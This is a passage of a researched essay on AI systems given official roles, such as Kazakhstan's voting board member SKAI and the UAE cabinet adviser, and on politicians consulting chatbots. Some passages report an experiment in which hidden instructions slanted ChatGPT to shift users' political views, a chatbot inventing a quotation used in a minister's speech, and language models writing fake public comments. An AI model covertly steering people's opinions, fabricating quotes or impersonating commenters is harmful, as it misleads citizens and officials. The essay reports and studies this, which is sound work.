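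The European Correspondent's *Ukraine breaks new ground with AI* (2024) reports that the foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said the ministry had not created the avatar "on a whim" but because it needed an efficient way to spread consular information in wartime. Ihor Rozkladai, a Ukrainian expert on media law, told Rubryka that the cause was a staff shortage, because government salaries can't compete with private ones. Both reasons are believable, but the avatar saves only the time a person would spend in front of a camera. Officials still have to write and check every statement, and they could post it as plain text. The ministry did handle consent better than Albania's government. It modelled Shi on the singer Rosalie Nombre, who took part without pay, whereas Diella's actor says she never agreed to play a minister.

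ION, a Romanian AI adviser, was meant to pass information from the public to the government. Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă introduced it at a government meeting on 2 March 2023. At the launch, its job was described as representing Romanians "like a mirror", according to Khatsenkova (2023) in *Romania's prime minister has hired the world's first AI government adviser*. The Bucharest company Humans.ai built it with Romanian researchers, according to the OECD. People could comment on a website or tag their posts on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram, and the software organised and summarised the comments for ministers, according to *Deep (Learning) State*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

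Unlike a mirror, a summary has to leave things out. Suppose 300 people write in about a hospital, 200 about long waits and 100 about doctors who expect bribes. If the software files all 300 under "waiting times", the minister may never hear about the bribes. ION could therefore have affected the government's aims, whereas the chatbots that drafted laws in Porto Alegre and Arizona did not. ION would also have favoured people who post their complaints online.

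There is no public example of a minister acting on one of ION's summaries. In an early controversy, the town hall of Ciugud accused ION of "stealing" an image from one of the town hall's films for a presentation video, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's AI government advisor accused of using image without permission*. Whoever ran ION's Facebook page apologised, dropped the image and replied that the national broadcaster had made the videos available. Ciucă left office in June 2023, and it is unclear what became of ION.

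### The UAE's adviser to everyone

The Emirati system has a much wider reach. On 20 June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). It would also advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Middle East AI News reports that the announcement followed successful trials with the cabinet, and that the system is meant to support decisions, produce immediate analyses and make policy more efficient.

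It seems to have started on time. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* describes it as present on all federal boards from January 2026. The government has since set a target of using agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own, in half of its sectors and operations within two years. In April 2026 it renamed the ministerial council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The council reviews policies and legislation submitted by federal bodies and makes recommendations to the cabinet, according to the Dubai Media Office.

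If all of these bodies use the system, the same software advises on a policy at every stage. Suppose a federal health agency wants to require clinics to buy a new kind of scanner, and the system estimates the cost at a tenth of the real figure. The agency's board approves the plan. The ministerial council and then the cabinet ask the system to check the cost, and both get the same figure. All three groups could have refused, but the council and the cabinet each have what looks like confirmation from the group before. Separate human advisers also make mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one.

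This is a risk in the design and may never have happened. The bodies presumably still have their own accountants, and nothing public shows how much weight ministers give to the system's output. No sample of its advice seems to have been made public. Cabinets keep their discussions private, so outsiders may not learn for a long time whether the advice has changed any decision.

### Kazakhstan's voting director

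SKAI is better documented. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presents it as a voting "digital independent member" of the fund's board. It runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and analyses the fund's rules, board decisions since 2008 and other papers. Nurlan Zhakupov, who heads the fund's management, called its arrival a "quantum leap" in which people and technology begin to decide together.

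The government owns the fund, and the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs its board. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), published by his office, describes SKAI's first meeting. SKAI supplied figures showing that the fund's companies had bought goods worth 721 billion tenge from Kazakh producers in the first nine months of 2025, up 75% from 411 billion a year earlier. It also forecast that the fund would greatly exceed its plan for the year because of a deal for locomotives.

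The meeting ended with an instruction to the fund's managers to support domestic producers more. The government had chosen this policy before SKAI joined, so SKAI should not be credited with the instruction, though the figures supported it. At the same meeting, Bektenov reminded the board of directives he had already given on the subject.

A director might have asked about two things in the same figures. The number of Kazakh producers with contracts fell from 516 to 497, so fewer companies were sharing much more money. The 2024 figures also list only 414 contracts with those 516 producers, against 7,227 contracts in 2025. There would normally be at least one contract per producer, so either the 2024 figure is wrong or the two years' figures measure different things. If it is an error, SKAI or whoever typed up the account may have made it. The account doesn't mention anyone questioning it.

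SKAI had taken part in six board meetings by the time of Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*. The report's account of SKAI does not mention whether or how it voted. In May 2026, a Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed*, gave the board's size as "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted. Samruk-Kazyna still listed SKAI as a member in August 2026.

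### Is SKAI's seat legal?

An AI probably can't legally be a director of the fund Samruk-Kazyna, because Kazakh company law, on its ordinary reading, allows only natural persons (human beings) to be directors. Ospanov (2025) sets out the problem in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a commentary from the law firm Unicase. When an association of minority shareholders raised it, the fund pointed to the special law on Samruk-Kazyna, under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov answers that this rule only settles who chooses the directors, and doesn't change who is eligible. That seems right, because if the power to elect removed every other requirement, the government could also elect another company to the board, which ordinary Kazakh law doesn't allow either.

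A director may not delegate the job, but SKAI can't upload its own papers or sign a ballot when the board votes in writing, so someone has to do this for it. That person could end up with something close to a vote on a board they weren't elected to, particularly if they also write SKAI's prompts.

A director who missed a meeting or voted against a decision can ask a court to annul it if the board broke the rules in making it. The fund's only shareholder, the government, can do the same, but it chose SKAI. Because the board decides on matters such as large borrowings and the pricing of shares, Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision. No one seems to have brought such a lawsuit. In Albania, by contrast, the Constitutional Court has explicitly said that software without legal personality holds no office.

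The word "independent" is also doubtful. An independent director has no ties to the company and is there to question its managers. SKAI works from the fund's own papers, on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. According to Ospanov, the fund's notice to the stock exchange called SKAI an independent director. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its reporting on 2025, lists four independent directors, all human.

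The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that SKAI has only one vote among several and that people set its prompts. He expects that outsiders will never learn what they are. If an operator asks SKAI to list the advantages of a loan, its answer will differ from the one it would give if asked whether the fund should borrow at all.

International Holding Company, based in Abu Dhabi, avoided the legal trouble by making its AI, Aiden Insight, a board observer in 2024. Aiden Insight follows the discussion and offers analysis and suggestions, but has no vote. SKAI could also do all of its documented work as a non-voting observer.

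### Chatbots on the ballot

Voters can reject an AI that runs for office, unlike one that is appointed. Denmark's Synthetic Party, an early attempt, did not reach the ballot in 2022. Its figurehead was Leader Lars, a chatbot trained on the ideas of Danish fringe parties since 1970 and meant to reflect the views of the 20% of Danes who don't vote. It is unclear why those ideas would reflect non-voters' views, since non-voters hadn't voted for the fringe parties either. The party needed 20,000 signatures to run in that November's election and had 11 in October, according to Dataconomy (2022). ZME Science (2022) reported 12 and considered the party little more than a publicity stunt.

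In 2024 Victor Miller, a library employee, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming. He promised to leave every decision to VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, a chatbot he had built on ChatGPT. Miller would be its "meat puppet", signing documents and going to meetings, according to Quartz's *Vote for me and I'll let AI call the shots*. He ran because the city had refused his request for records, which he had made anonymously. He said in an interview with CNN for Kelly (2024), *Mayor AI?*, that an AI would have known the law and released them. That is a fair argument for giving the records office a better reference tool, but not for letting a language model run the city, especially since language models sometimes invent laws.

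Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that a candidate must be a "qualified elector", meaning a real person, and must use the full name people know them by. He urged the city clerk to reject the application. Gray's opinion was not binding, and Miller stayed in the race, arguing that he himself was the candidate and that Vic was short for Victor. Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball* reports that he won 327 votes, about 3%, in the August primary. He conceded the next day.

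OpenAI interfered with VIC more than the state did. In June it shut down the public version for breaking its rules against political campaigning, although Miller said VIC still worked on his own account. If he had won and kept his promise, a private company could at any time have switched off the system making the mayor's decisions, or changed those decisions by updating the model.

OpenAI also cut off AI Steve, a chatbot in Brighton, on England's south coast. The businessman Steve Endacott was standing for the British Parliament under that name, and voters could talk to the chatbot and suggest policies. If elected, Endacott would attend Parliament in person and vote as AI Steve's policies required, even where he disagreed, according to Popular Science's *AI candidates are running for office*. No law would have required him to do so. He also headed Neural Voice, the company that made AI Steve,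 so he would have had a good deal of control over the system that was supposed to bind him.

The official result in UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024* lists "AI, Steve" last of eight candidates, with 179 votes (0.3%). The candidate of the Monster Raving Loony Party, a joke party, got 257. NDTV reports that Britain's election watchdog issued a clarification about the candidacy, but there seems to have been no court case, presumably because a human was ready to take the seat.

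The most recent AI candidate is Gaitana IA, which was on ballot papers across Colombia on 8 March 2026. It ran for the Senate's Indigenous seat and for the House of Representatives in the state of Sucre. According to Acosta (2026), in *'Gaitana IA'*, it won neither and received under 3,000 votes, less than 2% of those cast for the Indigenous seat. The Brazilian Report's *An AI avatar runs for a legislative seat in Colombia* describes the candidacy as community-run and AI-fronted. If the community does run it, the AI's role is to present the members' views, and it would have had much less independence than VIC.

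### The penguin and the party funds

In September 2025, Koki Okumura, the new head of Japan's Path to Rebirth party, announced that its real leader would be an AI in the form of a penguin. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor, had founded the party that January. All 42 of its candidates lost in the Tokyo assembly election in June, and all ten lost in the national upper house election in July, Tokyo Weekender reports. Ishimaru left, and Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student at Kyoto University who works on AI, won the contest to replace him.

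Okumura remained the leader in name because the law requires a human representative, according to Ukrainian News' *Japanese party plans to appoint AI in form of penguin*, which relays a CNN report. According to the same article, the penguin would make all key decisions. TRT World describes a narrower role, in which the AI would decide matters such as how to divide the party's resources among its members but would not dictate their politics. The party had no policy platform.

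Dividing the money still gives power inside a party, since a candidate without any may have to give up. An AI could divide it by a published formula, which would at least be predictable, but somebody would have to choose whether the formula favoured newcomers or members with a chance of winning. When Okumura made the announcement, he had not decided how or when to introduce the AI. It is unclear whether the AI has ever allocated any money.

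### Were they after publicity?

AlgorithmWatch describes Albania's Edi Rama as one of many men who have claimed, since at least 2017, that AI would improve on politicians. It calls their record a "chronology of failure". IT specialists who spoke to Fergana News called SKAI a publicity stunt, though one thought good training data could make it useful.

Publicity was a large part of the Synthetic Party's purpose. It wanted people to think about AI's importance and how governments could hold AI accountable. The party had 11 signatures, but it did fairly well at getting publicity, with coverage in Le Figaro and Al Jazeera. One of its founders now gathers AI parties and virtual politicians from around the world at art exhibitions, according to a page at Aarhus University, and is helping to develop a party called MIT KI ("with AI") for the 2027 mayoral election in Linz, Austria.

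The governments gave practical reasons, such as faster analysis, better-informed boards and fewer staff in front of cameras. These justify using the software, but hardly giving it a title. A title reliably brings press coverage, but Samruk-Kazyna's directors could read SKAI's analysis before a meeting without electing it to the board, and Romanian ministers didn't need an honorary adviser to get a summary of public comments.

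One better argument for a seat is that a manager can leave an unwelcome memo out of the board's papers, but it is harder to skip a listed member when the chair asks each member for a view. If SKAI's output on each item went into the minutes, directors who ignored a warning about a bad loan would have to explain themselves later. This would only help if someone outside the board could read the minutes and the managers did not control what information SKAI received.

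The documents are enough to judge the AI's influence in only some of these cases. The ministry's own description of Victoria Shi rules out any influence on content. None of the AI candidates won, so they never had public power. Descriptions exist of what ION and the Emirati system are for, but no public record shows either playing a part in a decision. The evidence on SKAI falls in between, with one detailed account of a meeting but no published votes.

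The fund's plans won't necessarily make SKAI's influence clearer. Samruk-Kazyna has introduced more than 35 AI agents for work such as procurement, finance and legal support. It is extending them to its companies and wants AI to take part in 70% of decisions within two years. A decision would presumably count towards the 70% even if a manager only glanced at an AI summary and then did what they had already intended. A more useful figure would be how often the board decided against SKAI's recommendation, or changed its mind because of it.

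## Do heads of government take advice from chatbots?

Some say they do. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often asks chatbots for a second opinion, and his Estonian counterpart has described using AI to keep up with the press. An American official told TIME magazine that Donald Trump asked a chatbot about Venezuela shortly before US forces seized its president. Unlike Kazakhstan's SKAI or the Emirati cabinet's AI adviser, these chatbots have no title or seat, so a leader can consult them without telling anyone. The best record comes from a lower-ranking minister, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, whose questions to ChatGPT in his official role are public, along with its answers.

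### Kristersson's second opinion

Kristersson spoke to the business newspaper Dagens industri in an interview published on 3 August 2025, according to Thanh Danh's *AI in government?* (2025). He said he used AI quite often, if only for a second opinion, and asked it questions such as "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He named ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, and said such tools help with analysis but do not replace political decisions, according to Euronews' *Primeiro-ministro sueco usa IA para tomar decisões no governo* (2025).

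His two questions carry different risks. The first is a request for facts, which a chatbot may get wrong or leave out. If he asks what other countries have done about phones in schools, and the chatbot lists three bans but omits a country that tried one and gave it up, he may end up too confident. The second is a request for objections. This is sensible, since a prime minister's staff may hesitate to tell him he is wrong, and a bad objection does little harm if he recognizes it as bad. But he didn't say which decisions he had in mind, or whether an answer had ever changed one.

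Some of the criticism was about security. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned that these services are not subject to the controls that government material requires. Kristersson's spokesperson replied that no security-sensitive information goes into them and that he uses them only for general analysis and preliminary assessments. This addresses the risk to secret documents better than the risk that his questions reveal his thinking. A prime minister who asks whether Sweden should do the opposite of a planned tax rise has told a foreign company that he has doubts about it.

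Others worried about the quality of the advice. Virginia Dignum, who works on responsible AI at Umeå University, said that AI has no political opinion of its own and only rephrases views from its training. She feared that relying on it for simple things would lead to overconfidence. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she said. According to Gizmodo's *Prime Minister of Sweden Dragged for Admitting He Uses ChatGPT*, Signe Krantz wrote in the newspaper Aftonbladet that AI mostly guesses and that chatbots tend to write what the user seems to want.

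Kristersson also had defenders, including one in Dagens industri, according to PC Gamer's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. The argument in his defence is that asking a chatbot is like any other reading a politician does. This answers Dignum's slogan well, because Swedes didn't vote for the prime minister's civil servants, newspaper or friends either, and they can still hold him responsible for what he decides after consulting them.

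The comparison with newspapers works less well for bias. Everyone who buys Aftonbladet gets the same editorial, so people who disagree can respond, and regular readers know which way the paper leans. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, and the answer depends partly on how that person phrased the question. If Kristersson got a slanted summary of the research on rent controls, nobody else would be able to notice.

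Kristersson did not lose his job over the affair. His centre-right bloc narrowly lost the September 2026 election, but the Social Democrats' leader, Magdalena Andersson, could not form a government, and Kristersson began a second term on 4 December as head of a four-party minority government, according to ABP Live's *Ulf Kristersson Begins Second Term As Sweden's PM, Heads Four-Party Minority Government*. There is no sign that chatbots played a part in the election or in his return to office.

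Kristersson's own office has restricted one of the tools he named. On 26 October 2026 the Government Offices, which include the prime minister's office and the ministries, blocked the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers. Gulf News' *Sweden bans direct access to ChatGPT and Claude on government work computers* reports that Mikael Wettercrantz, their director of digitalisation, warned that using such services without a contract could have "consequences for our information security". The move followed an internal audit at Sweden's transport administration, which had found staff using about ten AI services widely and in risky ways. Mediafax's *Securitatea datelor* mentions the criticism of Kristersson only as background.

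The block is narrower than headlines about a ban suggested. Staff can use Microsoft's Copilot, and some can still reach the models behind ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform called Intric, according to *ChatGPT-Sperre in Schweden und der Fall Schatten-KI*. The block roughly addresses Fischer-Hübner's concern but not Dignum's objection, because a second opinion from Copilot can be just as slanted as one from ChatGPT's website.

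### What Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT

In January 2025 Kyle told the website PoliticsHome that he often had conversations with ChatGPT. A New Scientist reporter wondered whether freedom of information law, which lets anyone ask for documents that public bodies hold, would cover them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records that his department refused a request for his entire history. A narrower request, for what he had asked as secretary of state, succeeded on 11 March. The department's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions with their answers.

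| What Kyle asked | What ChatGPT supplied | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience | Four science and technology podcasts | Where he spoke |
| Which of them had the most listeners | Two names, without settling which was bigger | Where he spoke |
| Why small and medium-sized businesses in the UK are slow to adopt AI | Ten reasons, then five kinds of remedy | Policy |
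| What digital inclusion means, and then how to define it | A long explanation and a short one | The wording of a speech or plan |
| How to explain antimatter and quantum physics simply | Explanations for a lay audience | How he talked about science |

A press officer or an encyclopedia could have answered most of these questions. Only the one about small businesses comes close to policy advice. Kyle asked for the causes, but ChatGPT also recommended awareness campaigns, cheap ready-made products, grants and subsidies, training, and partnerships with technology companies. ChatGPT's defaults entered the draft laws in the same way, without anyone asking for them.

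The advice is reasonable and very general. A minister with a fixed budget needs to know whether cost or lack of skills holds more firms back, and by how much, but ChatGPT gave no figures for Britain and no sources. Kyle's officials could have written much the same list, and would probably have included survey evidence.

On the four tests, Kyle set the aim each time and ChatGPT supplied content he could easily have got from someone else. The released text doesn't date the individual questions, so nobody can match them to his speeches or decisions. If a grant scheme for small firms had followed, the log would be evidence only that he had read a recommendation that civil servants and business groups also make.

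The log is also incomplete, because the department treated many of Kyle's other conversations as private and withheld them. A politician's private and official use are hard to separate, since a minister who asks a chatbot at home, out of curiosity, whether nuclear power is worth the money may remember the answer in a cabinet meeting.

New Scientist called the release a world first, and researchers in Canada and Australia asked how to make similar requests. Many of those requests failed, but a request in April 2025 established that Feryal Clark, then Britain's AI minister, had not used ChatGPT in her official capacity. When the reporter asked how Kyle's department had handled the original story, it rejected the request as vexatious.

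### Ministers who abstain, and staff who don't

Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the current AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking up their posts in September 2025, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). But both use AI outside work, and Narayan has reportedly used ChatGPT for "core research" in a personal capacity, so chatbots could still have a fair amount of influence on what he knows.

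Leaders may also rely on AI indirectly, through their staff. The British government uses an AI tool called Consult to analyse responses to consultations, and says it sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. A minister who has never used ChatGPT can still read a briefing that depends on how Consult sorted the responses.

In November 2026, an aide to Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, was photographed on a train asking ChatGPT about a draft speech. Rowe reports in *No 10 insists PM writes 'most of his own speeches'* that the chatbot suggested how to make the speech "a little more emotive" and preferred one of two passages because it moved from miners to their families and then to the wider community. Burnham's office said that the draft already existed, and the suggestions reportedly went unused.

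Burnham later spoke about how mines and factories had created choirs, sports teams and working men's clubs. This slightly resembles the passage ChatGPT preferred, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced him, because people had already written both passages. At most, ChatGPT helped an aide choose between them.

Ebba Busch, then Sweden's deputy prime minister, gave a speech containing a quotation that ChatGPT had invented and attributed to a real person. OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) records that she apologised in August 2025. Checking with the supposed speaker by email would have exposed the fabrication. The chatbot supplied a sentence for an argument that Busch wanted to make anyway, so its influence on her politics was slight.

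Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, has described his use of AI in more detail than Kristersson has. The Ukrainian news site European Pravda, citing the Estonian broadcaster ERR, reported in February 2026 that he uses AI to summarise newspaper articles, look for connections between texts, alert him to certain events and make simple presentations. Work that used to take half a day now takes him five minutes. He warned that AI text can read smoothly and still be inaccurate, and that facts and links about Estonia in particular need checking.

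Michal's caution covers errors in what the AI tells him, but an article it never mentions is harder to catch. If his alerts pick up a strike at a port but miss a shortage of nurses, he may deal with the port first. The effect may be small, because he chooses what the system looks for, has a staff and presumably still reads a newspaper. Unlike Kyle's questions about podcasts, though, the alerts bear on what a prime minister pays attention to.

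### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

The most serious claim concerns Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On 1 October 2026 TIME reported that Trump had spent hours questioning Grok in the Oval Office in December 2025, with Musk present. According to an official who was there, Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the operation the following month, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump afterwards thought Grok was "ingenious", according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026).

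Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026) raises a possibility that the public evidence doesn't support. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when the meeting took place, so he had chosen to confront Maduro before he asked. Grok's answer was also a common view of Maduro, which Trump could have heard from many officials, exiles and newspapers. An answer that agrees with what a president already wants to do can still make him act sooner or with less hesitation, but showing that it did so here would require knowing how undecided Trump was in December.

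The source is anonymous, and TIME's report included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange. OK! Magazine's *Donald Trump Refuses to Say What He Uses AI for* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he uses AI. When they asked what for, he replied, "Oh, I don't want to tell you that."

This case differs from Kristersson's because Musk was present. He had advised Trump, and he controlled xAI, the company that made Grok. If Musk had given his own opinion on Venezuela, Trump would have known whose it was. An answer from Grok could seem neutral, even though xAI had trained the model and could change its instructions. Nobody has shown that xAI shaped this answer, and Grok would probably have given a similar one about Maduro's popularity without any interference.

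In late October two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked Trump to preserve his and his aides' exchanges with chatbots. They argued that both the questions and the answers fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They also asked for a closed briefing by 11 November on record keeping, security and outside companies' access to the conversations. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that a White House official said the administration keeps all the records the law requires. It is unclear whether the briefing took place.

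The letter also cites an American strike on an Iranian school, which killed 123 children, and a near-miss with a misidentified Chinese ship. Raskin and Garcia blame excessive reliance on AI for both. But The Korea Times points out that neither incident supports the claim about Maduro or shows that Grok had any role. If a record of the Grok exchange survives, historians may one day be able to read it, as New Scientist's readers read Kyle's.

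### Did a chatbot write the American tariff formula?

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced new tariffs on most countries, which he called reciprocal. The journalist James Surowiecki quickly worked out that the administration had based the rates on trade deficits, not on other countries' tariffs. For each country, it had divided America's goods trade deficit by the value of the goods America imported from there, then halved the result, with a minimum of 10%. The United States had a deficit of $17.9 billion with Indonesia on imports of about $28 billion, or 64%. Half of that is 32%, which was Indonesia's tariff.

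The US Trade Representative's office published a more complicated formula, with Greek letters for how strongly imports respond to prices and how much of a tariff reaches those prices. It set these at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1, so the formula reduces to the simple division.

People on social media then asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an easy way to calculate tariffs that would even out trade deficits, and got much the same method. Many concluded that someone in the White House had also asked a chatbot.

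The resemblance is poor evidence that officials got the formula from a chatbot, though they may have. Anyone looking for a single percentage that grows with a country's deficit will soon think of dividing the deficit by the imports. Language models also learn from human writing, and the Washington Post noted similarities between the formula and a method that Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, had published during Trump's first term. A chatbot and an official could therefore have arrived at the formula separately or from a common source. The White House attributed the calculations to its Council of Economic Advisers.

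A prompt or draft from before 2 April could show whether a chatbot supplied the tariff formula, but none has become public. If a chatbot did supply it, it had considerable influence on the rates, such as 32% for Indonesia and 10% for Britain, but little on the aim, since Trump had wanted higher tariffs for decades.

### Did ChatGPT help to choose Nepal's prime minister?

In September 2025, protests by young people brought down Nepal's government. Many protesters used Discord, an online chat platform, to discuss who should lead the country until new elections, and a poll there favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She became interim prime minister on 12 September. In some retellings, the protesters chose her with ChatGPT's help.

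The claim that ChatGPT helped to pick Nepal's prime minister goes well beyond the evidence. The forum had more than 100,000 members, so at least one of them probably asked a chatbot about the candidates, and ChatGPT may have informed some of the discussion. But a screenshot of one member's conversation couldn't show how many voters saw the answer or changed their minds because of it, and Karki already had a national reputation for opposing corruption. Nepal's president, not the poll, appointed her, after talks that involved the army and representatives of the protesters.

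### What experiments show

Experiments, unlike these anecdotes, can compare people who got a chatbot's advice with similar people who got different advice. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They randomly assigned each person to a version of ChatGPT with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. They created the slant with hidden instructions, such as telling the model to answer as a radical Republican.

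In one task the participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as a wildlife law from 1900, before and after talking to the chatbot. In the other they played a mayor with spare money to divide among schools, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They divided the money, discussed their choices with the chatbot and then divided it again. They exchanged about five messages with the chatbot on average.

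Participants moved towards the chatbot's slant in both tasks, including those whose own party leaned the other way. People who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less. The mayor's task is a fair model of Kristersson's habit, since he too says he has a plan and then asks for a second opinion. It is less realistic in that the study's chatbot had a hidden instruction to be a radical, which his does not.

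Ordinary chatbots can also change people's political preferences. For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three commercial models before the 2024 election. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, but they tended to speak better of Biden, and his lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. These were preferences stated in a survey, which are limited evidence of how chatbots affect votes and weaker evidence of how they affect policy decisions.

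Research on officials gives a more mixed picture, and much of it concerns software that makes predictions, not chatbots. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They tested whether people trust machines too much by comparing advice labelled as coming from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. The officials did not follow the algorithm more often. The experiment came soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, so these officials may have been unusually wary.

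In another experiment, reported in Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen's *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Dutch police officers followed AI recommendations mainly when these matched their own judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not change how much the officers trusted them. This fits the story about Grok fairly well. An AI adviser that people believe when it agrees with them will seldom change the direction of a policy, but it can remove doubts they should have kept.

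### Would a prime minister react in the same way?

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on heads of government, but there are reasons to expect chatbots to influence their decisions less than the participants'. Fisher and colleagues chose subjects on which most people had no settled view, whereas a party leader has usually argued about taxes and schools for decades. The imaginary mayor could also change the budget alone, while a Swedish prime minister has to persuade a finance minister, three coalition partners and enough of the opposition, any of whom can object to an idea whether or not they know it came from a chatbot.

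These protections have gaps. Prime ministers also decide on many subjects they know little about, and presumably those are the ones on which they most want a quick second opinion. Political experience doesn't prevent bad reasoning either. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone as other people to common reasoning errors, and more inclined to stick with a policy because they had already put money into it.

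The participants exchanged a handful of messages with a chatbot, while Kristersson may have exchanged thousands. With that much use, he may have learned where it is unreliable, as Michal says he has for Estonian facts, or he may have stopped checking its answers, as Dignum fears. A short experiment can't show which effect repeated use has.

A small shift also matters more in a leader. When a study participant moves 5% of an imaginary city's money from schools to policing, no real budget changes. Sweden's central government spends more than 1,000 billion kronor a year, so a prime minister who moved a thousandth of it would redirect over a billion kronor. His advisers could well talk him out of it, but they would be less likely to if they had asked the same chatbot the same question.

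## Have AI-generated public comments changed a regulation?

Unlike a prime minister who asks a chatbot for advice, an official who reads public comments on a proposed regulation may not know whether a person or a machine wrote them, or whether the people named as senders have ever heard of the proposal.

Nobody has shown that AI-written comments changed a regulation. The closest case is in Southern California, where an air-quality agency rejected limits on gas appliances in June 2025 after receiving more than 20,000 opposing emails, sent through a company that advertises its use of AI. It is unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails, how many of the named senders had agreed to send them, and whether they decided the vote.

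### Fake comments before ChatGPT

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. It received more than 22 million comments. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

The broadband industry funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. The campaign paid marketing firms to find real supporters, but most of the firms used names and addresses they already had and falsely claimed that those people had consented. A 19-year-old college student sent about 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules, using software that invented the senders.

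None of this required a language model. The data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments for repeal that somebody had assembled from interchangeable phrases, so that each looked slightly different. The manufactured comments probably made little difference to the result. The FCC voted three to two for repeal, along party lines, and its chairman had opposed the rules since 2015. Ryan Singel of Stanford University later found that 99.7% of the comments that were not form letters opposed repeal.

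Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tried the same thing with AI in October 2019. Idaho wanted to make some people work as a condition of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and the federal government was asking for comments. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early language model, on older comments and had it write 1,001 new ones. The government's website accepted them, and they made up more than half of all the comments on the plan. When Weiss asked people to tell his comments from human ones, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

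He then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments. His experiment showed that one student could supply most of the comments in a consultation without copying a sentence. Because he withdrew them, it did not show whether officials would have changed anything in response.

### Three practices with one name

News reports use "AI-generated comments" for practices that have little in common.

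| Practice | Did the named person agree? | What AI can add | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gets help with their own comment | Yes | Clearer wording, translation, relevant rules | A tenant asks ChatGPT to tidy up her letter about heating costs |
| A campaign sends many versions of one message | Yes, often by clicking a button | Variation, so that the letters don't look like copies | A lobby group's supporters each send a differently worded email |
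| Somebody comments in other people's names | No | Speed and variation | The marketing firms of 2017, which managed without AI |

A forged comment is a lie about how many people hold a view. A reworded form letter is closer to an exaggeration, since the sender does object to the rule but may never have thought about it until a campaign got in touch, and the varied wording hides the campaign's role. If a platform rewrites the text after a person clicks "send", she has consented to the position but not to the words submitted under her name.

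### The emails to the air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years on two rules about gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. As Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, manufacturers could still have sold gas heaters under the final version, but would have paid $50 to $500 for each one. Electric heat pumps were to reach 30% of sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. The district expected the rules to save about 2,500 lives. On 6 June 2025, its board rejected them by seven votes to five and sent them back to a committee.

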